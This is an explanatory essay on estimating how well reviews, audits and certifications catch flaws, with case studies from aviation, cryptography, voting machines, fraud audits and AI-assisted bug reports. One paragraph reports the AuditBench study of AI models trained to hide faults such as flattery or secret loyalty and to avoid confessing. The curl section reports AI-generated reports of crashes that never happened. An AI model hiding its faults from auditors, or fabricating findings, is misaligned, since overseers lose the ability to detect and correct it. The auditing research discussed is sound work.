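If the crash would destroy both beacons or neither, the detection rate was only 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For an area that started with a 50% chance of containing the wreck, hearing no signal would lower that chance to about 7% if the beacons failed independently and 22% if they failed together. Stone and colleagues gave more weight to the beacons failing together and settled on a detection rate of 0.77.

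Because they doubted the beacons, they drew another map that assumed neither had worked. In April 2011, searchers found the wreck within a week. It was in an area that the ships had thoroughly covered and that had a high probability on the new map. Investigators later connected one recovered beacon to a fully charged battery and got no signal.

A review can fail in the same way if, for example, the company gives the reviewers an old version of the software. As with the seven keys on one disk, repeating the review doesn't help if every round shares the same weakness. If there is a 30% chance that such a failure affects every round, and reviewers otherwise miss one flaw in ten, one round leaves a 37% chance of missing a flaw, and more rounds cannot bring that below 30%. The treasurer would learn more from checking which version the reviewers received than from paying for a fourth round.

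### Planting flaws

You can estimate a review's detection rate by hiding some flaws in the system and counting how many the reviewers find. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed this for software in 1972. Suppose someone plants 20 flaws in the payment system, and the reviewers find 10 of them along with 15 genuine ones. If they found genuine flaws at the same rate as planted ones, there were 30 genuine flaws and 15 remain.

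The treasurer needs no expertise for this but has to trust whoever plants the flaws and removes them afterwards, as she does when testing candidates on a practice system. She should also allow for luck, because a reviewer who finds 10 of 20 planted flaws could plausibly have a true detection rate from about 27% to 73%. If the reviewer also found 15 genuine flaws, that range implies that between 6 and 40 remain undiscovered.

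Planting flaws also helps when reviewers find no genuine ones. If a reviewer finds 18 of the 20 planted flaws and nothing else, the estimated detection rate is 0.9, which you can put into Bayes' rule. If the reviewer finds only six, the estimated rate is 0.3, and the same clean result is much weaker evidence that the system has no genuine flaws.

All this assumes that planted flaws are as hard to find as genuine ones. If they are easier to find, the reviewers look better than they are and the estimate of how many flaws remain is too low. In the example where reviewers found 15 genuine flaws, if the true detection rate for genuine flaws is 25% rather than 50%, 45 remain instead of 15.

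The difference can be much larger than that. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) tested eight fuzzers, which are programs that look for bugs by feeding software huge numbers of varied inputs, using more than 83 years of processor time. In 16 of the 20 targets, the fuzzers together found 828 of 978 planted bugs, or 85%, but none of the 50 genuine bugs that people had already reported in the same software. Mills's method would have put the number of genuine bugs left at zero. Bundt and colleagues think a likely reason is that the planted bugs were close to the code that runs most often, where fuzzers spend most of their effort.

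Detection rates also depend on how the flaw was planted. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 AI models to have a fault, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and to avoid admitting it. Another AI model then investigated each one and named up to ten suspected faults. It identified the real one in 35.5% of attempts by ordinary conversation and in 58% with the best additional tool. That tool raised the rate above 80% for models that had learned the fault from documents describing it. It helped much less with models trained on examples of the behaviour, and hardly at all if those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. A company that reported only the rate above 80% would greatly overstate how well the investigator detects faults planted in other ways.

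### Comparing two teams

The treasurer can avoid planting anything if two teams review the system separately. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found 6 of the first team's 12 flaws, so its detection rate seems to be about half. Its 10 discoveries should then be about half of all the flaws, which makes 20. Together the teams have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, leaving about 4. In general, if the teams find n₁ and n₂ flaws with m in common, the estimated total is

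n₁ × n₂ / m.

Biologists use this formula, known as capture-recapture, to count wild animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every flaw is equally easy for a given team to find. If the teams share notes, their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. The estimate is too high if they divide the work, which reduces the overlap, or if they describe the same flaw so differently that nobody notices the match. The treasurer may therefore need technical help to compare the lists.

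Unequal difficulty causes the most worrying error, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones. Suppose a system has 20 easy flaws and 20 hard ones, and each team has an 80% chance of finding any given easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding any given hard one. On average, each team finds 16 easy flaws and 2 hard ones, and about 13 of the flaws they find are the same. The formula estimates a total of 18 × 18 / 13, or about 25 flaws. The teams have found about 23 different flaws, so the estimate implies that about 2 are left, when there are actually about 17, nearly all of them hard.

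Experiments on software inspection have found errors in this direction. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, by Briand, El Emam and colleagues, tested the formula and more elaborate versions of it, including some that allow for some defects being harder to find than others. The data came from NASA software professionals who had separately looked for defects in eight documents describing what a program should do. The researchers already knew of the defects in each document, so they could check the estimates. The typical estimate was too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the best versions were typically wrong by 5% to 16%.

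With only two inspectors, the formula often gives no answer. Briand, El Emam and Freimut, in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, tried every pair of inspectors on four of the NASA documents, and the simple formula failed for 29% of the 66 pairs. It fails when the two inspectors find no defects in common, because m is then zero. Another version occasionally gave about four times the true number of defects.

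Researchers have tried to use data from earlier inspections to correct the estimates, with mixed results. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam (1995) tested a document with spelling and grammar mistakes. They also got estimates that were too low, and proposed grouping the mistakes by how many inspectors had found them. In *An Experimental Evaluation of an Experience-Based Capture-Recapture Method in Software Code Inspections*, Runeson and Wohlin (1998) found that a correction based on experience improved the estimates for program code. But *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) reports that adjusting for errors in past estimates had theoretical limitations, and the data confirmed them.

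*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) concluded that researchers had mostly evaluated capture-recapture and that the field still needed experience of using it. The method works best as a warning. If two competent teams each find a dozen serious flaws and share only one, the treasurer should expect many more that neither team found. A large overlap is much weaker reassurance, since it may only mean that both teams found the easy flaws. If both teams find nothing, the formula gives no estimate of how many flaws remain.

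### What the arithmetic leaves out

Planted flaws test reviewers only on kinds of flaw that somebody already knows about. Before 2017, those probably didn't include the kind behind KRACK. Two teams with the same training may also both miss an unfamiliar kind of flaw, in which case neither team's list would show any sign of it.

The treasurer can allow for this by keeping two probabilities. Suppose she starts with a 50% chance of a familiar kind of flaw and a separate 10% chance of one that the reviewers wouldn't recognise. A clean report from reviewers who detect 90% of familiar flaws lowers the first probability to about 9% but leaves the second at 10%, so her total risk is about 18%. More reviews of the same kind couldn't bring it below 10%. The 10% is a guess, and she should make it larger for a new kind of system.

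Even extensive testing can miss the one bug an attacker finds. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Ross Anderson imagined an IRA member searching for a way into a British Army computer while an army tester, with far more time and help, tries to find the same bugs first. Suppose the software contains a million bugs and both people find them at random. After a year, the tester has found 100,000 bugs and the attacker has found one, but the chance that the tester has also found the attacker's bug is only 10%.

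An attacker who knows which tools and checklists reviewers use does even better than one who searches at random. They can ignore everything those would catch, and the tester's 10% chance then falls towards zero. A dishonest programmer can likewise test a backdoor against the usual tools before adding it. A detection rate measured on accidental flaws therefore overstates how often reviewers will catch flaws chosen to evade them.

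### Reading the terms of a review

Most reports don't give a detection rate, but a non-expert can often tell from the terms of a review that the rate must have been low. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the results of red teams, groups that search an AI system for weaknesses, can change significantly with who is on the team, its instructions, how many rounds of attack it attempts and which tools the system can use. A red team's failure to find a risk therefore doesn't show that the risk is low.

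Scope is usually the easiest thing to check. Stone and colleagues assumed that a French ship's sonar search for Flight 447 in August 2009 had a detection rate of 0.9 inside the rectangle of seabed it covered and zero everywhere else. The treasurer can do the same with a report on the payment firm's website that left out its connection to the bank. If she thinks a serious flaw has a 40% chance of being in the part the reviewers examined, and their detection rate there was 0.9, their rate for the whole system was 0.36. If she started with a 50% chance of a flaw, a clean report lowers it to 39%, compared with 9% if the reviewers had examined the whole system at the same detection rate. She should also check that the version they examined is the one now in use.

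Reviewers can find flaws only in what they have access to. Those who saw only the public website were unlikely to notice that an internal program stores card numbers without encryption. Reviewers should state in the report whether they had the source code, internal documents and accounts on the system, and whether they could question the engineers. They should also list what they asked for and didn't get.

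Readers can divide the lines of code by the hours spent to see how fast the reviewers would have had to read. If two people spent a week each on 200,000 lines, they had about 80 hours in total and would have had to read about 42 lines a minute to cover it all. Many of the programmers in the earlier code review experiments missed a serious flaw in fewer than 150 lines. Reviewers can reasonably concentrate on the riskiest code, but they should say which parts they skipped.

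The treasurer should also find out who chose the reviewers and who decided whether to publish. Suppose the firm orders three independent reviews, each with a detection rate of 0.6, and shows her only a clean one. If there is a flaw, all three will find it only 22% of the time (0.6³), so the firm has a 78% chance of getting at least one clean report. If she initially thought a flaw was 50% likely, the clean report should lower her estimate to 44%, rather than the 29% she would calculate if she thought it was the only review. She can ask the firm to list every review it commissioned in the past few years, or have the charities choose the reviewers and receive the report directly.

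Finally, she needs to know what would have counted as failure. A clean report doesn't rule out flaws that the review's rules classify as acceptable. If the firm excluded any attack that begins with a stolen staff password, the reviewers could have emptied its accounts that way and still written a clean report. This is a particular problem with AI systems. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that practitioners have no agreed criteria for assessing the results of red-teaming, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when the percentage of attacks that succeed can count as a measurement of safety. Before the review starts, the treasurer can ask the reviewers to write down which results would make them advise her not to use the system.

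## What outside reviews have caught and missed

The treasurer can spot some reviews that were bound to fail by reading their terms, but the terms don't show how reviews usually go wrong. Inquiries into famous failures give some idea, because investigators have worked out what the reviewers knew, what they could see and who paid them. These cases are a poor guide to how often reviews fail, because there is no inquiry when a regulator correctly approves an aircraft.

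### A change the regulator did not follow

In March 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX, an update of an airliner it had first approved in 1967. Two crashed soon after take-off, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, control software called MCAS acted on false readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down by tilting a surface on the tail.

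The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) gives the fullest account of how the FAA came to approve MCAS. The review panel came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Boeing had designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed, then found in test flights that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, and extended MCAS to correct this. Boeing's safety analysis covered revision C of the software's requirements, but the low-speed settings came in with revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. Boeing did not update the analysis because it considered high speed the critical case. It also assumed that several mistaken activations would be no worse than one, since the pilots would correct the trim after each.

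The panel also questioned how Boeing met the limit on the probability of a hazardous MCAS failure, which was one in ten million, or 10⁻⁷. Boeing combined the probability of the failure with a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres at the time. If Boeing simply multiplied the two, the failure itself could have a probability as high as 10⁻⁷ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴, or one in ten thousand. In the panel's view, the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance meant for choosing test flights.

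Someone with no training in aeronautics could have noticed that the analysis was for revision C and the aircraft had revision E, or asked where the factor of a thousand came from. But the FAA's staff were badly placed to do either. The agency lets manufacturers' employees make some decisions on its behalf. It initially delegated about 40% of the 737 MAX's certification plans to a unit inside Boeing, and later delegated more, including safety documents on MCAS that it had first kept for itself. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's aircraft programmes.

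The material the office did receive was hard to use. Boeing had scattered the description of MCAS across several documents, many of them revised from the previous model's. According to the panel, the FAA's specialists could not have learned from these which signals MCAS relied on or how far it could move the tail. The FAA got only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design, and important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal papers. The description of MCAS was also removed from the draft pilot manual, so the FAA group that assessed training needs was not fully aware of MCAS either.

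PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) summed up the findings by faulting Boeing for withholding key information and the FAA for lacking the expertise to understand MCAS. Some of the FAA's engineers did have little experience with important parts of the project. Yet the panel believed that the design would probably have been safer if the FAA had been involved in certifying MCAS. That suggests the agency could have found people able to see the problem if they had known there was something to look at.

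The panel had the advantage of hindsight, since it knew from two crashes which system to examine. It credited the FAA's certification process with a major part in a very good safety record of one fatal airliner crash worldwide for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. The panel did not recommend ending delegation, which most aviation authorities use. It wanted the FAA to have enough experienced engineers that it would never have to delegate work for lack of them. It had found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing staff who did delegated work, and wanted them to be able to speak to the FAA without fear of reprisal.

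### A safety case written as paperwork

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British regulations introduced in September 2002 required one for military aircraft. The Nimrod was a patrol aircraft made by BAE Systems. According to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems wrote the first two parts of the Nimrod's safety case, and the Ministry of Defence team in charge of the fleet wrote the third. They finished in 2005, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser.

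On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had touched something hot in a part of the aircraft that the crew couldn't reach and that had no fire protection, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes him as saying that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and so treated the safety case as a "tick-box" exercise. The RAF had added in-flight refuelling only in the 1980s, so for part of that time the aircraft had flown without one of the features that contributed to the danger. In November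 2004 a hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been taken as a warning.

Haddon-Cave was a barrister, and some of his most damaging findings required no engineering knowledge. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards on its list "open" and about 30% "unclassified". It had not made this clear to the ministry's team, and QinetiQ had backed the work without reading BAE's reports. Anyone who opened those reports and counted the open and unclassified hazards could have seen that the job was unfinished.

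All three organisations had competent engineers, and the ministry was supposed to be an intelligent customer, but nobody involved had a reason to find problems. QinetiQ's client was the ministry's team, which wanted the safety case finished and was writing part of it. The ministry later accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations in Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009), including those for a new approach to safety cases and an independent airworthiness authority.

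### A flaw in certified chips

The German company Infineon makes security chips that generate secret keys for identity cards, laptops and login devices. Many of these products held certificates under two respected schemes, the American FIPS 140-2 and the international Common Criteria. In both, the manufacturer pays an accredited laboratory to examine the product. In October 2017 Czech researchers announced that keys from a widely used Infineon software library were weak, a flaw they named ROCA. Certified devices had contained it since at least 2012, according to the researchers' own page, CRoCS's *ROCA*.

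The keys were for RSA, a common encryption method. An RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two large secret primes, and the method is secure only if nobody can work out the primes from N. Software normally picks them almost at random. To save time, Infineon's library built each prime p in the form

p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M).

Here M is the product of many small primes, the same for every key of a given size, and "mod M" means the remainder after division by M. Only k and a differ from one prime to the next, so there are far fewer possible primes than if they were chosen at random. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, 2017) describes how to recover the primes from N alone. For keys of 2,048 bits, a standard length, *Reconstructing ROCA* (Bernstein and Lange, 2017) quotes a time of less than 100 years on a single processor core. An attacker with a thousand cores would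 need at most about five weeks.

Recognising a weak key takes very little computation. M is a multiple of 11, and every power of 65537 leaves a remainder of 1 or 10 when divided by 11, so both primes in a weak key and their product N do too. Only 20% of sound keys share this property, and repeating the test with other small primes soon makes a coincidence practically impossible. The researchers offered online testers, so a person who knew no mathematics could check a key in seconds. On 3 November Estonia blocked the affected national identity cards, which its citizens can also use to vote, and started replacing their certificates. anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) reports that officials had found no sign of identity theft.

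Accredited laboratories employ specialists, so they probably didn't miss the flaw for lack of skill. They may have concentrated on whether the chips resisted tampering and produced working keys, and accepted the method of choosing primes without checking it. Cryptographers elsewhere could not read Infineon's library, and the Czech group found the pattern by studying the keys it produced. Bernstein and Lange then worked out much of the attack from the group's partial announcement of a flaw, and published their account within three weeks.

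### A weakness that no reviewer recognised

Outside reviewers for years missed a flaw in SIKE, an encryption scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, even though they had access to its underlying design, which had been public since 2011. From 2017 cryptographers around the world examined it as a candidate for new US standards, and Microsoft offered $50,000 for breaking a small version. In July 2022 NIST kept it in the competition for another round of study. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium published an attack that recovered a key for the smallest full version in about an hour on a single processor core.

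Users of SIKE had to publish extra points on a curve along with their public keys. Several cryptographers had worried about these points, but nobody had found a way to use them against the scheme as proposed. Castryck and Decru did so with a theorem that the number theorist Ernst Kani had published in 1997. David Jao, one of SIKE's inventors, said afterwards that mathematicians have published a great deal that cryptographers, himself included, don't understand well. Castryck and Decru were cryptographers too, so only the theorem came from outside the field.

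The scheme's designers were missing the same knowledge as its reviewers, so this failure of expertise was not the expertise gap that step 3 of the argument describes. A layperson had no chance of spotting the weakness. But NIST had not yet adopted SIKE, so a customer who followed the rule of waiting for the final standard would have been safe from this attack without understanding any of the mathematics.

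### Voting machines, reviewed twice

In the United States, laboratories chosen and paid by the manufacturers used to test voting machines against federal standards, and the details of the tests usually stayed confidential. In January 2007 the public learned that federal officials had barred Ciber, one of the main laboratories, from approving new machines because it couldn't document that it had done all the required tests.

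That year California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, commissioned the University of California to examine voting machines from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia that the state had already approved. The computer scientists Matt Bishop and David Wagner led teams that had the machines, manuals and source code, and permission to attack the systems. In only a few weeks, they found serious weaknesses in all three. Malicious software planted on one Diebold machine could spread to the others through the equipment election officials used to prepare the election and count votes. In August Bowen withdrew the state's approval and restored it with strict conditions.

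The manufacturers and some county officials complained that the attackers had advantages no criminal would have, including the source code, and that the tests ignored seals, guards and poll workers. These are fair objections to any claim about how likely an attack was, but they don't show that the machines themselves were secure. A seal also protects a machine only if someone checks it and knows what to do when it is broken.

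Bowen was a lawyer and could not have found these flaws herself. She picked reviewers who didn't depend on the manufacturers, used the state's buying power to get them the code, and published most of what they found. The earlier laboratories could see the code too, but they tested it against a standard with few requirements about deliberate attacks, and their clients wanted a pass.

### Outsiders with help from inside

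The physicist Richard Feynman had no background in rocketry when he joined the commission on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. At a televised hearing, he clamped a piece of rubber seal from a booster rocket and dropped it into iced water. When he removed the clamp, the rubber didn't spring back. The shuttle had launched on an unusually cold morning, and a stiff seal had let hot gas escape.

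Any viewer could follow the demonstration, but Feynman had help working out where to look. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against launching in the cold. A fellow commissioner, General Donald Kutyna, steered Feynman towards the seals. Kutyna revealed years later that the astronaut Sally Ride had passed him NASA data on how the seals behaved at low temperatures.

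Feynman also tested a safety claim by asking different people the same question. He had three engineers and their manager each write down the chance that an engine failure would stop a shuttle from completing its flight. The engineers' answers ranged from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 300, while the manager eventually said 1 in 100,000. NASA's managers gave a similar figure for losing a shuttle, and Feynman pointed out that at that rate they could launch a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose only one. Before *Challenger*, shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss. By the rule of three, that record supports only a claim that the risk was below about 12% per flight. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. Asking the question about engines took no special skill, but few outsiders could have got the engineers to answer it.

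John Carreyrou, a reporter for the *Wall Street Journal*, had no laboratory training when he began looking into Theranos in 2015. The company said it could run hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Investors had valued it at $9 billion, and its board had included two former US secretaries of state but few people who knew anything about blood tests. Carreyrou's first lead came from a pathologist and blogger who found the company's public explanation of its technology implausibly vague.

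Former employees, including a laboratory director, then told Carreyrou that Theranos was using its own device for only a small fraction of its tests and running most of the rest on ordinary commercial machines. He also had his blood tested by Theranos and by an established laboratory, and several results disagreed. He could use witnesses and documents to show that the company wasn't doing what it said, without having to judge whether the chemistry could work in principle.

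A state inspector with more expertise than Carreyrou had learned less about Theranos. Carreyrou recounts in *Bad Blood* (2018) that when the inspector visited in 2013, the company showed only the part of the laboratory with the commercial machines. Federal inspectors who returned in 2015, after a former employee had complained, found problems serious enough to endanger patients. Theranos later withdrew two years of results from its device, and in 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors. Other journalists had written admiring profiles of Holmes without checking the technology, so lay outsiders do not reliably catch such problems. Carreyrou succeeded because insiders took some risk to talk to him.

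### How companies discover fraud

Accountants have audited companies for far longer than anyone has audited software, and survey data show how often they detect fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members every two years about frauds that people commit against their own employers. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15% and reviews by managers 13%. External auditors first detected at most 3%, although 83% of the victims had outside auditors checking their accounts. External auditors therefore first detected at most about 4% of the frauds at audited organisations (3/83).

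More than half of the tips came from employees, and about a third from customers and suppliers. Most of these people were presumably not accountants. They had noticed something wrong, such as an invoice for work that nobody had done.

These percentages are not detection rates, because a fraud that an employee reports first can't also be counted as the auditor's discovery, and the survey omits frauds that nobody found. The sample isn't random either. ACFE's *Report to the Nations* (2026) explains that each examiner described the largest case they had recently investigated, and that 2,402 of the 10,276 responses were usable. External audits are also mainly meant to check that accounts are free of errors large enough to mislead readers, not to find fraud. The frauds that external auditors did catch had a median loss of $334,000, compared with $138,000 for those revealed by tips. Audits may also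 deter some frauds. Victims with external audits had a median loss a third lower than victims without, but they probably had other safeguards too, so the audits may not be the reason.

Even so, someone reviewing a company's security could learn from these figures that giving employees a safe way to report problems may be more useful than another inspection.

### Auditors paid by those they audit

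An auditor whose client can hire someone else next year has a reason to avoid reporting bad news. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories in Gujarat, India, had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers randomly selected some of these factories and, for two years, assigned each an auditor at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other engineers repeated some of their measurements.

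Under the usual system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were often above it. Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Both groups of auditors came from the same profession and used the same methods, so differences in skill can't explain the result. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't separate the effect of who paid the auditors from the effect of the repeat measurements.

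A current dispute concerns audit reports that may have involved hardly any checking. Business customers often ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on how the supplier protects data. Delve, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2023, sells software that automates much of the preparation. In March 2026 an anonymous critic, DeepDelver, alleged in *Delve* (2026) that the company fabricated evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and that the audit firms then approved them without proper checks.

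Delve denies this. It replied that it doesn't issue reports, that customers can choose their own auditor, and that what the critic called fake evidence was only templates, according to The American Bazaar. Its founders called the accusations a "targeted cyberattack", The Tech (2026) reports. Delve has since parted ways with Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it, according to Infinity Compliance.

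The critic's evidence included hundreds of leaked draft reports. Cyber Matters' *The Delve Reckoning* states that 493 of 494 were essentially the same document, down to the grammatical errors, and that all 259 reports covering a period of operation recorded no security incidents. Shared templates could explain the repeated wording, but not conclusions written before any audit. *The Delve Reckoning* treats the absence of incidents as close to a miracle, but how unlikely it is depends on what counts as an incident. If each company independently had a 5% chance of a reportable incident, the chance of no incidents at all 259 is 0.95²⁵⁹, or about 1 in 590,000. If each had a 1% chance, it is 0.99²⁵⁹, or about 7%.

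Whatever the truth about Delve, a person who knew nothing about security could have seen that the reports were nearly identical, but only by comparing several, and each customer normally saw one. Mondaq's legal commentary *The Delve Scandal* advises buyers to ask about independence, scope and later changes, much as the treasurer would.

### Comparing the causes

A review can miss a problem because the reviewers lacked expertise, couldn't see what they needed, depended on the claimant, or examined the wrong thing. A reviewer depends on the claimant if the claimant pays them, employs them or writes their conclusions. The table applies these categories to the reviews that failed. Some of the entries are matters of judgement.

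| Review | Lacked expertise | Lacked access | Depended on the claimant | Wrong scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA, 737 MAX | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| QinetiQ, Nimrod | No | No | Yes | No |
| Laboratories, Infineon chips | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Probably |
| Cryptographers, SIKE | Yes | No | No | No |
| Laboratories, voting machines | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| State inspector, Theranos | No | Yes | No | No |
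| Auditors of Delve's customers, as alleged | No | No | Yes | No |

Dependence on the claimant was the most frequent problem, appearing in five of the seven reviews, or four of six excluding the disputed one. A lack of expertise clearly mattered in only two, including SIKE, where the best experts in the world also lacked the relevant knowledge.

This count can't show that dependence caused the failures. Claimants pay for most certification, so they would have paid the reviewer in most failures even if the payment did no harm. Investigators can also read a contract more easily than they can establish what a reviewer would have understood, so the count may understate the importance of expertise. The Gujarat experiment is much better evidence that dependence does harm, though it concerned routine measurements rather than a search for unknown flaws.

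The successful reviewers were all independent of the people whose claims they checked, but none relied on independence alone. Bowen's teams had the source code and the skill to read it, while Feynman and Carreyrou had insiders who told them where to look. An independent reviewer without that access or those insiders would have been in the same position as the Theranos inspector, who was able to judge a laboratory but saw the wrong one.

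## Non-experts who review with the help of AI

Non-experts who have a product's source code or test records, but no insider to explain them, can now ask an AI model, often for a few dollars. If the model matches the expertise of the company's engineers, it may close the expertise gap between the company and the reviewer. But the reviewer then has to judge the model's work, and the gap between reviewer and model may be just as wide.

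### Correcting the experts

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert would typically need up to a day to solve one. The models worked without human help but could search the web and write programs, and the researchers compared the models' final answers with the specialists' own. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of under $3 per problem.

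At first Astra seemed to have done worse, because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. But when they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. Once the specialists had corrected these errors, Astra's answers proved right every time. Nobody had asked Astra to check the solutions, but its different answers gave the specialists a reason to look at them again. A layperson using the original solutions would have marked Astra's correct answers wrong.

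Astra and a specialist could have made the same mistake, since some specialists had used AI tools on their own problems. Their answers would then have agreed, and probably nobody would have rechecked them. The test also covered only questions with a definite answer, whereas a security reviewer who reports no further flaws has no known answer to check that against.

### The curl project

The curl project provides an unusually detailed record of AI-assisted security review. Curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations in devices such as phones, cars and televisions. Daniel Stenberg, who has led the project for almost thirty years, publishes figures on the security reports it receives.

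In 2019 the project began paying people who reported genuine flaws. According to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 such reports by July 2025. But about 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop", and only about 5% of all reports had described a genuine vulnerability. In slides for a talk, Stenberg showed that one reported crash had not happened and that the technical readings that seemed to document it were fictitious.

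Three or four members of the security team worked on each report, for half an hour to three hours each. With one genuine vulnerability in every 20 reports, the team did 30 to 240 hours of skilled work to find each one. Stenberg added a form that asked whether the sender had used AI, but LWN, a news site for programmers, reports that people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning them didn't work either, because they could open new accounts. The project ended the rewards in January 2026.

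Stenberg thought that many of the senders sincerely believed they were helping. They had a document that looked like an expert's report and no way to tell that it was false. Meanwhile, other people were getting useful results from AI. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of October 17, 2025 that the project had worked through 809 possible problems found by two specialised AI tools. About 15%, or roughly 120, were real and were fixed, though not all were security flaws. The people running those tools were skilled, but they also had better tools than someone pasting code into a chatbot, so skill may not explain the whole difference.

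The reports then improved quickly. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote in April that 15% to 16% now described confirmed vulnerabilities, although they were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025 and nearly all involved AI. Ending the rewards may have deterred some of the worst senders. But in an interview for etn.se's *New problem*, Stenberg credited mostly better tools, and people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, had told him they saw the same trend. In November he wrote that false reports had practically disappeared since the spring.

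The curl project confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in roughly the first ten months of 2026, as many as came through the reward programme in its first six years. Specialists had already examined the code many times, so they had probably missed many of these, although programmers also introduce new flaws as they change the code.

Good reports also became a problem because there were so many of them. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying in May that more than one report was arriving per day and that his wife had become worried about his working hours. The project refused all reports in July to give its team a rest. In October it began handling less serious flaws in public, partly so that outsiders could help assess them.

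### Deciding which findings matter

In November an automatic scanner run by Anthropic sent the project 45 findings that it classed as vulnerabilities. In Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*'s account, the team reached these verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but only 5 of the 45 (11%) were vulnerabilities. In the last case, its proposed repair would have created the vulnerability it reported. A non-expert who applied every suggested repair would have made curl less secure in that respect.

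A scan in May with Mythos, an Anthropic model then available only to selected organisations, had produced similar results. Its report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but Stenberg's team accepted only one. Three of the others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described. In curl's case, AI has made it much easier to notice and investigate possible flaws, but experts still do a great deal of the work of evaluating them.

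The team's verdicts are also judgements, made by the people who have to deal with the consequences. The project raised its threshold for calling a bug a vulnerability during 2026, partly because it was overloaded. One person whose report it had classed as an ordinary bug appealed to MITRE, the organisation that settles disputes about the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. MITRE agreed with the project after four months. A customer who received the scanner's 45 findings and the maker's reply that 40 of them weren't vulnerabilities would, like Goldman's novice, face two experts who disagree.

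### Novices with and without AI

The closest controlled studies had novices answer technical questions or attack practice systems, rather than review a company's claims. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Some could use several leading AI models from 2025, while others had only the internet. Those with AI were about four times as accurate, but both groups scored low, with over 17% of answers right with AI and about 5% without.

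Scores from experts working without AI were available for four of the tests, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so they might have done better with more time.

The AI models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. A person who copied a model's answers would have matched its score, so the novices must have lost points by choosing a weaker model, asking poor questions or rejecting correct answers. They could compare several models, but evidently still couldn't tell which answers to keep.

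In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly gave half of 157 people access to AI chatbots for a set of security challenges. They generally found no statistically significant benefit. On the easiest challenge, AI raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and technical users' by 5. Hardly anyone finished the harder challenges, with or without AI.

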